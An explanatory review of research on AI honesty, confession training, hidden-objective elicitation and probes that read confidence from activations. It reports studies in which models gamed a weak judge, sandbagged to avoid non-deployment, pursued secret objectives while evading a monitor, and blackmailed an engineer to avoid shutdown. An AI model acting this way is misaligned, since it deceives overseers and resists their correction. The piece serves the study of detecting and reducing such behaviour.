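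The argument is strongest for blatant misconduct, where evidence is easy to produce, and much weaker for subtle misconduct. If a judge would catch a trick only once in 1,000 cases, a denial succeeds 99.9% of the time. Honesty is then the better strategy only if the judge accepts an honest account more than 99.9% of the time, and a judge that rarely notices the trick may well have trouble following an explanation of it.

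OpenAI tested the path-of-least-resistance argument by deliberately training a model against a weak judge. The model had to write sentences of prescribed lengths, such as alternating 12 and 18 words, and the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to print "(12)" after sentences of other lengths, and the judge became worse at spotting failures as training went on. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure. This result supports the argument in a case where the fault is easy to verify once pointed out.

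OpenAI reports that, averaged over tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. The model would therefore have failed to confess about one violation in 18 if it had misbehaved in 80% of cases, but more than one in five if it had misbehaved in 20%. OpenAI attributes almost all the missed confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not noticed its mistake.

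In a later, somewhat improved training run, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, its confessions after training were more likely to list the misbehaviour as a failed objective and less likely to express uncertainty. Training changed the confessions little when the model had behaved well.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly, in which the prompt warned the model that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. In most of the failures, it admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to stay below the threshold. Barak and colleagues treat these as borderline cases, but the confessions left out the motive, which is harder for a judge to verify than a wrong answer. They also warn that a model may answer developers'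 questions honestly but not mention problems nobody thought to ask about.

### Training on admissions

Developers can also train a model to imitate examples of honest reports. Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) did this in *Spilling the Beans* with just 770 short conversations, built from 385 school-level questions. Each question appears once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the assistant always replies honestly. They trained GPT-4.1 on both the initial answers and the honest replies, so it learned to make occasional mistakes as well as to admit them.

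The researchers tested the model on four long tasks that had nothing to do with school questions. In each one, the system prompt gave the model an objective alongside the user's request and told it to keep that objective secret. One task was to book flights for a group of visitors while secretly choosing only American Airlines, although its flights were far more expensive. Afterwards they asked the model whether it had hidden goals.

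Without the training, GPT-4.1 always denied having hidden objectives. With it, the model's answers identified them almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.98. (F1 combines the share of hidden objectives the model admitted with the share of its admissions that were correct, and 1 is perfect.) Follow-up questions recovered between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task, up from none. On three of the four tasks, giving the model an innocent cover story to use under questioning made little difference. The training changed only what the model reported. It still pursued the hidden objectives and evaded a monitoring model about as often as before.

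Two variations help to explain why so little data had such a large effect. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a model only on the admissions, supplying the wrong answers as context. This model revealed no details of its hidden objectives. Before any of this training, GPT-4.1 already judged its school-level answers correctly 99% of the time, so practising honest admissions on them taught it nothing. In the second, they trained it only to give the wrong answers. That lowered the figure to 72%, creating some dishonesty that training on the admissions could correct.

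A later experiment used very hard questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong every time, usually giving the same wrong answer. The model therefore believed that answer, in roughly the sense that the MASK benchmark uses. Training it to admit, correctly, that the answer was false mostly stopped honesty from spreading to new tasks. Training it to affirm the false answer it believed restored much of that spread. A developer who grades admissions against an answer key could therefore teach a model to contradict its own beliefs whenever they are wrong. To avoid this, the developer would need to know what the model believes as well as what is true.

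The training also made GPT-4.1 less likely to obey the system prompt when a user's request conflicted with it, from 72% of the time to 61%. The secrecy order was in the system prompt, so disobedience may explain some of the model's new candour. Li and colleagues think it contributed but was probably not the main cause. They also note that the hidden objectives came from the prompt, and that a model that had picked up a bad goal during training might not be able to describe it.

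In November 2025, Anthropic researchers compared honesty methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known flaw for use in such tests. The study covered 32 of them, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*, a summary of the study, describes five test settings in which models state things they believe to be false. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best, raising the share of honest answers from 27% to 65%. That is a large gain, given that the researchers had trained the models to lie in three of the five settings and the honesty data was unrelated to those lies, but about a third of answers were still dishonest. Training only on self-reports raised the share of honest answers to 52%, according to Samuel Marks, whose group at Anthropic did the work.

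Success on a model organism can be misleading. Basani, Tan and Li worry in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that further fine-tuning may simply erase the planted behaviour. A model that has lost the ability to keep its secret will look honest even if it hasn't learned to be honest.

Models whose dishonesty was not planted for an experiment are a better test. Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) used Qwen3 models, which their Chinese developers trained to censor sensitive subjects. These models often state falsehoods about the Tiananmen protests, for example, but sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge. General honesty fine-tuning was among the most reliable ways to get true answers from them, which suggests that its success in the Anthropic study did not come only from erasing planted lies.

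### Honesty or thoroughness?

Marks is less convinced that OpenAI's confession training made the model more honest, though he accepts that the confessions improved. His argument starts from the same observation as the admissions experiments, that practice at telling the truth helps only where a model would otherwise have lied. OpenAI trained on its ordinary tasks, which give a model no particular reason to lie in a follow-up report, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training. Marks thinks the trained model probably became more thorough, checking more instructions and listing more faults.

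Gabriel Wu and Boaz Barak, two of the OpenAI researchers, conceded much of this. Barak agreed that the tests were chosen to provoke bad behaviour in the answer, not dishonesty in the confession. The team examined failed confessions from before and after training and found no intentional omissions in either set, so there was apparently no deliberate lying in those tests for the training to remove.

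Wu disputed a stronger version of the criticism, that the model had merely learned what its grader rewarded. Wu explained that the grader used in training scored the accuracy of the whole report, while the judge used in the tests had different instructions and looked for one specific misdeed. Marks withdrew the stronger criticism. Wu allowed that a subtler version might still hold, because the training grader seemed to favour longer confessions, which have more chances to mention the misdeed. False confessions also rose slightly on some tests.

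Wu's best evidence for a gain in honesty was the word-count experiment, where the model learned to fool the judge in its answers while confessing in its reports. But the experiment lacked a control model trained on the same hackable task without confession training. Wu expected such a model to confess less, and Barak expected its accuracy to stay flat. Marks expected that its confessions would not get worse and might improve, because a model that learns a trick may also get better at recognising it. Without that control, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from confession training.

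They also disagree about whether a separate place for honest reports helps. Marks's group trained models to write the truth inside a specially marked block. In some experiments, they also trained the ordinary assistant to lie about the same questions. The block did no better than general honesty training, and models lied inside it about the same things. Barak remains cautiously optimistic that a separate report can work if developers train it at scale across all their tasks.

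Thoroughness may be enough for people who read the confessions, because a model that checks its work harder and reports more faults is more useful even if it is no more honest. The difference between thoroughness and honesty matters when a model has detected a fault and has an incentive to hide it, and the published confession tests contain few such cases, if any.

### What identical text leaves open

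All these methods reward a model only for the text it produces. Suppose two models produce the same text, with the same probabilities, on every case that a grader sees. One bases its stated confidence on an internal estimate of whether its answer is right, while the other has learned a habit, such as stating 60% for dates of nineteenth-century engineering works. Both earn the same reward, so the developer cannot tell from their scores which one they have.

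The argument does not show that training produces habits, and for confidence the reward often favours the internal estimate. Suppose half of a model's answers about canals and railways have a 90% chance of being right, the other half have a 30% chance, and the model's activations distinguish the two groups. Under RLCR's reward, stating 90% for the first group and 30% for the second earns 0.45 on average, while stating 60% every time earns 0.36. Training therefore pushes the model to use whatever internal signal improves its score. Damani and colleagues suggest that RLCR beat a separate classifier on new tasks partly because the model can draw on the representations that produced the answer, but they didn't test this. Training stops favouring the internal signal once a habit based on visible features of the question scores as well on the graded cases.

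Barak and colleagues point out that a confessing model can also draw on the activations from its own earlier answer, including reasoning it never wrote down. They propose to test whether this helps by comparing a model's reports on its own transcripts with its reports on another model's. If it does equally well on both, it may be judging the visible text as an outside reader would.

The difference between an estimate and a habit matters most on unfamiliar questions. If a question is about an obscure canal missing from the training data, the first model's internal signal may be weak and its stated confidence may drop, while the second model's stays at 60%. The developer could catch this by testing more unfamiliar questions, so the limit comes from which cases have been graded, not from using behaviour to judge the model. Two models that wrote the same text in every possible situation would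 be interchangeable for the user.

Further testing doesn't help when nobody can check the claim. A grader can count the words in a sentence, but has no known answer to compare with a model's report of why it gave wrong answers, or of whether it doubts a proof that no human can follow. Honesty learned on easy claims may not carry over to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods for getting truthful answers on tasks that humans can't supervise, including methods that learn from easy cases, against three realistic difficulties. No method dealt reliably with all three.

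A model might also behave well because it recognises a test. Smith and Chughtai (2025) report a common argument that a capable enough model that strategically hides its aims would be very hard to distinguish from an honest one by its behaviour. They add that methods based on a model's internal states face many of the same practical difficulties as follow-up questions such as "did you just lie?"

The limit hardly matters in many ordinary uses. A company that uses a model to sort invoices doesn't need to know how the model arrives at its confidence figures if weekly sample checks show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. People can rely on a weather forecast in the same way. Developers who do need to know can use a probe's readings as training labels or put a lie detector in the training loop, though both methods have their own problems.

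### How far the training carries

How much this limit matters in practice depends on how well honest behaviour generalises beyond the training cases. The evidence on this is mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied misbehaviour by Anthropic's Claude models in fictional tests, where a model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research, or framed someone for a crime. The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios, had Claude respond, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it did not misbehave, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its misbehaviour rate on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the training responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with a larger dataset to about 1%.

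This success was narrow, because training on scenarios like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. It also made the tests less useful as a warning of misbehaviour. The developers got better results from a dataset in which the user, not Claude, faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens of this advice, the model did as well on the tests as it had with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it also scored best on a broad audit. Much depended on the quality of the writing. Misbehaviour was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution (Anthropic's description of how it should behave).

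Training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in one experiment. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning. These are good reasons to think that the effects of training on text can generalise widely, at least when the text teaches principles along with correct actions. But the tests measured models' behaviour, not whether their self-reports were true. After the constitutional training, models gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. We can't tell from the answers alone which of them, if either, reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

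Anthropic's released models showed both outcomes too. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail in those tests. But in situations very different from that training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which wasn't trained on such scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues caution that their tests cover a finite set of failures and that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work. Broad generalisation therefore seems possible, but developers have to test for it each time.

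Dishonesty may not spread easily either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* found that training mid-sized models on their own plausible but false reasoning had nearly the same later effects as training them on true reasoning. Even training on statements that contradicted a model's knowledge led to only a little dishonesty on unrelated subjects. This is reassuring for developers who accidentally reward some false statements. It also makes it less likely that models have a single general trait of honesty that training on a few examples could switch on.

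## Reading a model's confidence from its activations

A probe can estimate a model's confidence in an answer that nobody can grade, but researchers need thousands of graded answers to build one. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a fairly typical method to build probes for two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B.

### Building a probe

Each model answered about 10,000 quiz questions from TriviaQA. It reasoned in writing, then gave a short answer and a confidence score from 1 to 100. Another language model compared each answer with the answer key and marked it 1 for right or 0 for wrong. A human check of 200 answers found one clear grading error.

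For each answer, the researchers recorded a single activation vector (5,120 numbers for Qwen) at the last token before the final answer, after the model had finished its reasoning. They tried seven positions, and only this one worked well across models, datasets and settings. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that, at most layers, probes were better calibrated on activations from after a model's solution than on those from before it.

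Fitting the probe, p = σ(w · h + b), means choosing the w and b that make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the graded answers:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is the grade. For a reading of 90%, the loss is 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. As with the Brier score, the average loss is smallest when p equals the true chance of being right, so fitting the probe adjusts how high or low its readings are as well as how they rank the answers. The researchers also penalised large weights, because a probe with thousands of weights can otherwise fit chance patterns in 10,000 examples.

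The researchers fitted a separate probe at every layer and compared the probes on TriviaQA questions not used for fitting. They chose layer 24 of Qwen's 40 and layer 20 of Ministral's 34. They then ran the main test on 1,000 new questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from each of three other datasets, with each question answered ten times. A probe that had learned only patterns specific to TriviaQA would do badly on the other three datasets.

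The main variant is pooling, which combines the activations from many tokens instead of using one. The simplest pooling probe averages all the vectors and applies its weights to the average. An attention probe learns which tokens matter and takes a weighted average:

pooled vector = sum over tokens of aᵢhᵢ, with aᵢ proportional to exp(hᵢ · v)

The probe learns the vector v, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. A covariance probe reduces each token's vector to a few learned features, multiplies pairs of features and averages the products over the text. It can therefore use information about which features tend to be active at the same time.

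### How the readings compare with stated confidence

The probes did better than stated confidence in all 24 comparisons that Xi and colleagues made, covering two models, four datasets and three measures. These are the results for Qwen:

| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE: stated | ECE: probe | AUROC: stated | AUROC: probe | Brier: stated | Brier: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.184 | 0.081 |
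| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| NQ-open | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.416 | 0.177 |
| SimpleQA | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.532 | 0.076 |

Ministral showed the same pattern, with ECE falling from 0.247 to 0.023 on TriviaQA and from 0.627 to 0.043 on EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions results are the most persuasive because the probes, fitted on questions that the models mostly got right, stayed calibrated on questions that the models mostly got wrong. A probe that had only learned the average accuracy on TriviaQA could not have done this.

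The evidence from SimpleQA is weaker. Giving every answer a 7% chance of being right would produce a Brier score of about 0.06, which is better than the probe's 0.076. The probe correctly indicated that Qwen was rarely right, but it did little to identify which answers were right.

Qwen also gave no usable score for 28% of its NQ-open answers, which could have skewed the comparison. When Xi and colleagues kept only questions with enough valid scores, the average ECE over the four datasets was still about 0.45 for stated confidence and 0.05 for the probe.

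Even early layers carried some signal. Calibration and ranking were best about 60–65% of the way through the layers, and on the unfamiliar datasets they got worse towards the output. The probe that Damani and colleagues compared with their calibration reward read the final layer, which may partly explain why it did so poorly.

A small neural network did not consistently beat the linear probe. A classifier that used the length of the reasoning, the number of hesitations, the token probabilities and the stated score did clearly worse than the probe, with an AUROC of 0.86 on TriviaQA and an average ECE of 0.33 on the other datasets. So the probe picks up more than visible signs of doubt in the text.

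### When rescaling the stated number is enough

Probes do not always rank answers better than the model's stated confidence does. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast real events. The model receives a question, such as which court will hold a rapper's first hearing, usually with a few news articles. It then reasons, answers and gives a probability that its answer is correct.

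On 302 questions with ten forecasts each, a covariance probe at layer 21 had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76. The stated probabilities were nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. Forecasts stated at about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

Equal AUROCs mean that the probe was no better overall than the model's stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. The probe was better calibrated, but a developer might get much of that advantage by rescaling the stated numbers, replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44%. Isotonic regression, a standard way to do this, uses graded answers to map stated numbers to observed accuracy without reversing their order. Sarfati and colleagues did not test rescaled stated numbers on forecasts,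 so their main result does not show that the activations were needed.

Their other results support the probe more strongly. It was also better calibrated than the stated probabilities on questions from two unfamiliar news sources, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera stories. On the Al Jazeera questions, the AUROC of the stated probabilities fell to 0.59, a poor ranking that rescaling can't fix.

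The researchers repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models. For GLM-4.5-Air, the probe had an ECE of 0.10 against 0.26 and an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.69. Its advantage in ranking remained after they removed cases where a probability already appeared in the reasoning. For GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.05 against 0.29, but its advantage in ranking was no longer statistically clear after a similar check.

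Xi and colleagues tested rescaling Qwen's stated confidence. On TriviaQA, isotonic regression cut its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly better than the probe. The same mapping gave an average ECE of 0.274 on the other three datasets, where the probe averaged about 0.06. The mapping had been fitted to questions that Qwen usually answered correctly, so it still produced high confidence scores on datasets where Qwen was usually wrong.

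A developer can just rescale a model's stated confidence if those numbers already rank its answers well and the developer has graded answers to the kinds of questions users ask. Rescaling takes little compute and doesn't require access to activations. It is much less useful when the questions change or the stated confidence hardly varies. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) tested a small model whose stated confidence averaged 87–90% under every condition, even on very dark photographs, where its accuracy fell to 22%. A rescaling fitted on clear photographs raised the expected calibration error (ECE) on the dark ones from 0.65 to 0.76.

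Changing the prompt can also undo a rescaling. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing, where a wrong answer lost two points. Before the study, the researchers set 0.60 as the minimum rank correlation for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. The correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. The models gave a confidence of 90 or more in 87% of the numerical responses, but passed on more than a quarter of those same questions.

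A low ECE can also hide a poor signal, which Ghosh and colleagues showed by splitting the Brier score into parts:

Brier score ≈ reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability error is a squared form of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how far accuracy differs between answers with low and high confidence, and more of it is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right. The study compared three signals on 842 questions, after recalibration:

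| Signal | ECE | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Stated confidence had the best ECE and the worst Brier score. After recalibration, its values clustered near 28%, the models' average accuracy, so they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Agreement among samples was the most informative signal, but it requires generating ten answers instead of one.

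A probe's scale can also fail to transfer. Xi and colleagues applied their TriviaQA probe for Qwen to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, 94% of which the model solved. The probe ranked solutions much better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.64. But its ECE was 0.40, against 0.05 for stated confidence, because its readings were far too low. Stated confidence looked well calibrated here mainly because the model is nearly always confident and got nearly all of these problems right. Since the probe's ranking was still good, a developer could probably correct its scale with some graded mathematics answers.

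Sarfati and colleagues avoided this change of subject by training their mathematics probes on mathematics and testing them on competition problems. For ordinary Qwen3-8B, the probe had an ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.27 for the best alternative, rescaled token probabilities. They also tested a version of the model they had trained to state calibrated confidence. For that version, the rescaled stated confidence was slightly better calibrated than the probe (ECE of 0.125 against 0.143), but the probe still ranked solutions better than any alternative (AUROC of 0.93 against 0.87).

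### When the forecast moves and the reasoning does not

The forecasting study also looked at whether the model's written reasoning reflects the evidence it uses. Sarfati and colleagues took 354 questions, removed one news article at a time, and had the model forecast again. For each version, they averaged the stated probability over three runs. They also measured how much removing an article changed the wording of the reasoning, compared with the variation between runs of the same prompt.

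Changes in the reasoning were only weakly correlated with changes in the forecast (rank correlation 0.22 over 1,303 removals). The stated probability moved by more than five points in 460 cases, and in 107 of those (23%) the reasoning changed no more than it would have between runs of the same prompt. Some of the 107 may be noise, because an average of three runs can move five points by chance, and overlap in wording is a crude measure of whether an argument has changed.

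The model cited the evidence it used much more often when the researchers had added that evidence. They inserted a misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet, into the prompts for 489 questions. The model adopted and cited the false evidence in 81% of these questions, and adopted it without mentioning it in only 2.5%.

The researchers then checked whether a probe's reading moved when the forecast did. Across both experiments, the sizes of the two shifts had a rank correlation of 0.57, and the shifts went in the same direction 84% of the time. In the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same, the probe's reading moved by 6.5 points on average, and in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. When the forecast moved by a similar amount but the reasoning also changed, the reading moved by 8.8 points.

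The 0.57 correlation is not directly comparable with the 0.22 for the reasoning. It includes the inserted articles, and combining two experiments with shifts of different sizes can by itself raise a correlation. The probes also pool activations over the prompt, so removing an article directly changes their input.

Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a lie detector, which seems too strong. Leaving an influence out of an explanation is not necessarily lying, and the probe doesn't identify the missing influence. Anyone can see the forecast change without a probe by rerunning the prompt with the article removed. But the experiment shows that an internal signal related to correctness usually shifts with the forecast, even when a reader would see no difference in the reasoning.

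The written reasoning may omit influences partly because it has little effect on the forecast. Probes that read the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, already had an AUROC of about 0.76. When the researchers made a larger, 32-billion-parameter forecaster answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions and stated nearly the same confidence, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points.

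### Knowing the question or knowing the answer

A probe can have excellent scores and still fail to distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question. Suppose a model answers 20 questions ten times each. On half the questions, it gets nine of the ten answers right, and the probe reads 90% for all ten. On the other half, it gets one right, and the probe reads 10% for all ten. The readings are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.90, but every answer to a given question gets the same reading.

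The real probes were not far from this. Xi and colleagues calculated AUROC separately within each question that had both right and wrong answers. Over the four datasets, it was 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Counting how often the model gave each answer did about as well, at 0.64 for Qwen and 0.67 for Ministral. The researchers also sampled 32 answers to each TriviaQA question from Qwen. The answer with the highest probe reading was right for 77.8% of questions, and the most common answer was right for 77.1%. At least one of the 32 answers was right for 87.9% of questions.

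A probe that reads 35% for "1859" as the year the Suez Canal opened might give a similar reading for "1869". The user would have reason to look the date up, but the readings would be little help in choosing between the two.

*Inside-Out*, which reported a 40% gap between internal and external knowledge, seems to give a more optimistic picture. For each of about 1,700 questions, it collected 1,000 answers and counted how often a score ranked a right answer above a wrong one. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. Of the eight pairs of right and wrong answers, token probability ranked three correctly and the probe ranked all eight correctly. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000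 attempts.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, got much weaker results from two older models, Llama 2-7B and OPT-6.7B. They first reproduced an earlier finding that a probe on Llama 2 could classify simple true and false statements with about 83% accuracy. Many of the false statements were obviously wrong, such as one about zebras flying. They then had the models answer each TriviaQA question ten times and kept only questions with about as many right answers as wrong ones. On these answers, the probes averaged 55% to 59% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

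The two results are less contradictory than they look. Servedio and colleagues kept only questions on which the model was uncertain, which removed the differences between questions that make probes look good. They also had the probe label each answer true or false using one threshold for all questions, while *Inside-Out* tested only whether the probe ranked right answers above wrong answers to the same question. A probe can rank answers well within every question and still do badly with a single threshold. The *Inside-Out* probe also had an easier task in some ways, because it was trained on right and wrong answers to the same question and covered only four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or who is married to whom. Servedio and colleagues did not repeat the ranking test, so their results do not refute the *Inside-Out* result.

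The amount of hidden knowledge also depends heavily on the model, with a relative gap of 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Much of this knowledge was hard to use. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, compared with 22.3% using token probability. Accuracy reached 32.0% only when the researchers added the correct answer to the samples. The models probably encode some facts they fail to express, but the 40% figure overstates how much a developer could recover by reading activations.

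### Whose opinion is it?

A probe trained on an answer key predicts whether a grader would mark an answer right, which may differ from the model's own confidence. If a model usually gets canal dates wrong, the probe can learn to give low readings for questions about canals, even if nothing in the model functions as doubt.

One way to check for this is to test a simple classifier that sees only the words of the question. Ghosh and colleagues compared such a classifier with probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt and predicted whether the model's sampled answers would disagree. For factual recall, the probes became informative on average about 7% of the way through the layers. But in 9 of the 11 recall tests, the word-based classifier did at least as well as the probe at that depth.

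The probes did better deeper in the network. At its best layer, each recall probe beat the word-based classifier by 0.04 to 0.13 AUROC. The true advantage is probably smaller, because picking the best of 21 depths on the same data inflates the probe's score. Xi and colleagues didn't compare their probes with a classifier based on the question's words. Their good results on unfamiliar datasets make a purely word-based explanation less likely, but don't rule out that the probes detect types of question that models tend to get wrong.

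Probes can also assign high confidence to a model's wrong answers. In a separate test, Xi and colleagues asked Qwen multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When Qwen chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe's average reading was still 67%. The probe had been fitted on data that labeled similar misconceptions as wrong, but the activations apparently contained too little information to distinguish them from knowledge. The probe may reasonably measure the model's confidence in these answers, even though it is a bad predictor of whether they are correct.

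Researchers can get closer to the model's own confidence by training a probe to predict the model's behavior instead of whether its answers match an answer key. Ghosh and colleagues used agreement among the model's answers, and Kumaran used its later decisions to answer or abstain. In Kumaran's experiment on Gemma 4, the direction that predicted the decision was almost perpendicular to the one that predicted correctness. Two probes on the same activations can therefore give very different readings for the same answer, depending on what researchers trained them to predict.

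## Making stated confidence match the internal reading

When a model states 90% confidence but a probe reads 35%, a developer could show the user the probe's number. This requires running the probe alongside the model every time, and the model's text may still sound certain. Researchers have therefore tried to change the stated number, either by steering the activations while the model writes it or by fine-tuning the model to state what a probe would read.

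### Steering the number

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, took the first approach with Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which are small and at least two years old. They used three prompts:

- Correctness only: the model solves a problem, and the prompt doesn't mention confidence.
- Confidence only: the model rates from 0 to 100 how sure it is that it could solve the problem, without solving it.
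- Joint: the model gives the rating and then solves the problem.

With the first prompt, they sampled 50 answers to each question and trained a linear probe to predict the share that were right. With the second, they trained another probe to predict the model's confidence rating. On new questions, the probes for Qwen explained up to 55% of the variance in accuracy and up to 85% of the variance in stated confidence, so the activations carried information about both.

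Each probe's weights form a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cosine similarity = (w₁ · w₂) ÷ (length of w₁ × length of w₂)

Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. Qwen's accuracy and confidence directions had a cosine similarity below 0.04 at every layer, so moving the activations along one direction would hardly change the other probe's reading. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs but fails to use it when stating a number.

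The low cosine between Kumaran's two probes is weak evidence by itself in a space with so many dimensions. In a stricter test that supports the conclusion better, the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, and the activations kept 96–99% of their power to predict stated confidence. The two signals were still somewhat related, since the best-matched combinations of them had correlations of up to 0.40.

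Other work also finds a partial separation. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues report that a single linear feature controls how uncertain a model sounds, and that this feature correlates only moderately with how uncertain the model actually is about the meaning of its answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) found that the components behind stated confidence were concentrated in middle and late layers, while those that retrieve facts began in earlier layers. Changing ten components greatly improved calibration.

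Miao and Ungar also report that the relationship between confidence and accuracy inside the model reverses when it solves a problem while rating its confidence, which they call the "reasoning contamination effect". They computed a direction for confidence and another for accuracy, each by subtracting the average activation on low-scoring cases from the average on high-scoring ones. In Qwen, the cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the prompt asked only for confidence and −0.63 when it also asked for a solution.

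The name is doubtful because the joint prompt asks for the rating first and the researchers generally read activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate its rating. At most, the activations changed because the model would also have to solve the problem. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, rating an answer after writing it worked better than rating the question beforehand. On mathematics, the expected calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.33 to 0.28 in open models and from 0.29 to 0.21 in closed ones.

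To build a steering vector, Miao and Ungar gave the confidence-only prompt in 11 versions. Some told the model to doubt its mathematical abilities, and others told it to trust its reasoning. For each question, they averaged the activations from runs where the model stated more than 75% and subtracted the average from runs where it stated less than 25%. The average of these differences over all questions is the vector v, which they add as the model writes its rating:

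new activation = old activation + α × v

The steering vector v is rescaled to the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the steering. On mathematics problems, Llama's average confidence rating was 18% at α = −0.75, 45% without steering and 86% at α = +0.75. On trivia, a vector built from mathematics problems moved the average rating from 6% to 77% in Llama, but only from 53% to 64% in Qwen. The prompts told the model how confident to be, so the vector may encode an instruction to sound cautious more than doubt about the problem.

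Using the same α for every question would make the model more or less confident across the board. Miao and Ungar therefore choose a strength for each question in two stages. First, the accuracy probe reads the activations at the end of the question, and isotonic regression rescales the reading to give a target, c*. Second, they look up the strength that produces this target. To make the lookup possible, they try values of α from −2 to 2 on separate questions and record the average rating, g(α), at each one. Reading that curve backwards gives:

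α* = g⁻¹(c*)

If the probe's target is 35%, and steering with α = −0.4 gave an average rating of 35% on the separate questions, then α is set to −0.4. The model solves the problem in another run without steering, so steering cannot make its answer worse.

| Mathematics problems | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 |

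These are large gains, by factors of 3.4 to 10.6, but the researchers averaged 50 ratings per question to get them. A single rating would be noisier. Miao and Ungar also don't report how well the probe's rescaled reading did by itself. Steering only tries to make the model state that reading, so displaying it directly would be simpler and might be just as accurate.

*Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) describes a more selective method. It rescales the output of certain attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, only when a probe detects signs of a confident wrong answer. Both methods still need a probe whenever the model runs, and the original overconfidence returns if the probe is switched off.

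### Training the model to state the reading

Xi and colleagues use a probe only to prepare training data. In their method, Probe-SD (probe-guided self-distillation), the model answers each of 15,000 TriviaQA questions 20 times, giving its reasoning, an answer and a confidence score. The probe reads the activations just before each answer. A program then replaces the confidence score at the end, and any confidence number in the reasoning, with the probe's reading.

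For example, when asked which UK city was the first to become a European City of Culture, in 1990, Qwen3-14B answered York instead of Glasgow, the correct answer. It put its confidence at "around 85%" in its reasoning and gave 85 as its final score. The probe read 66.5%, so the program changed both numbers to 66 and left everything else alone, including the wrong answer. The new label is better than 85, but it still implies that York is more likely right than wrong.

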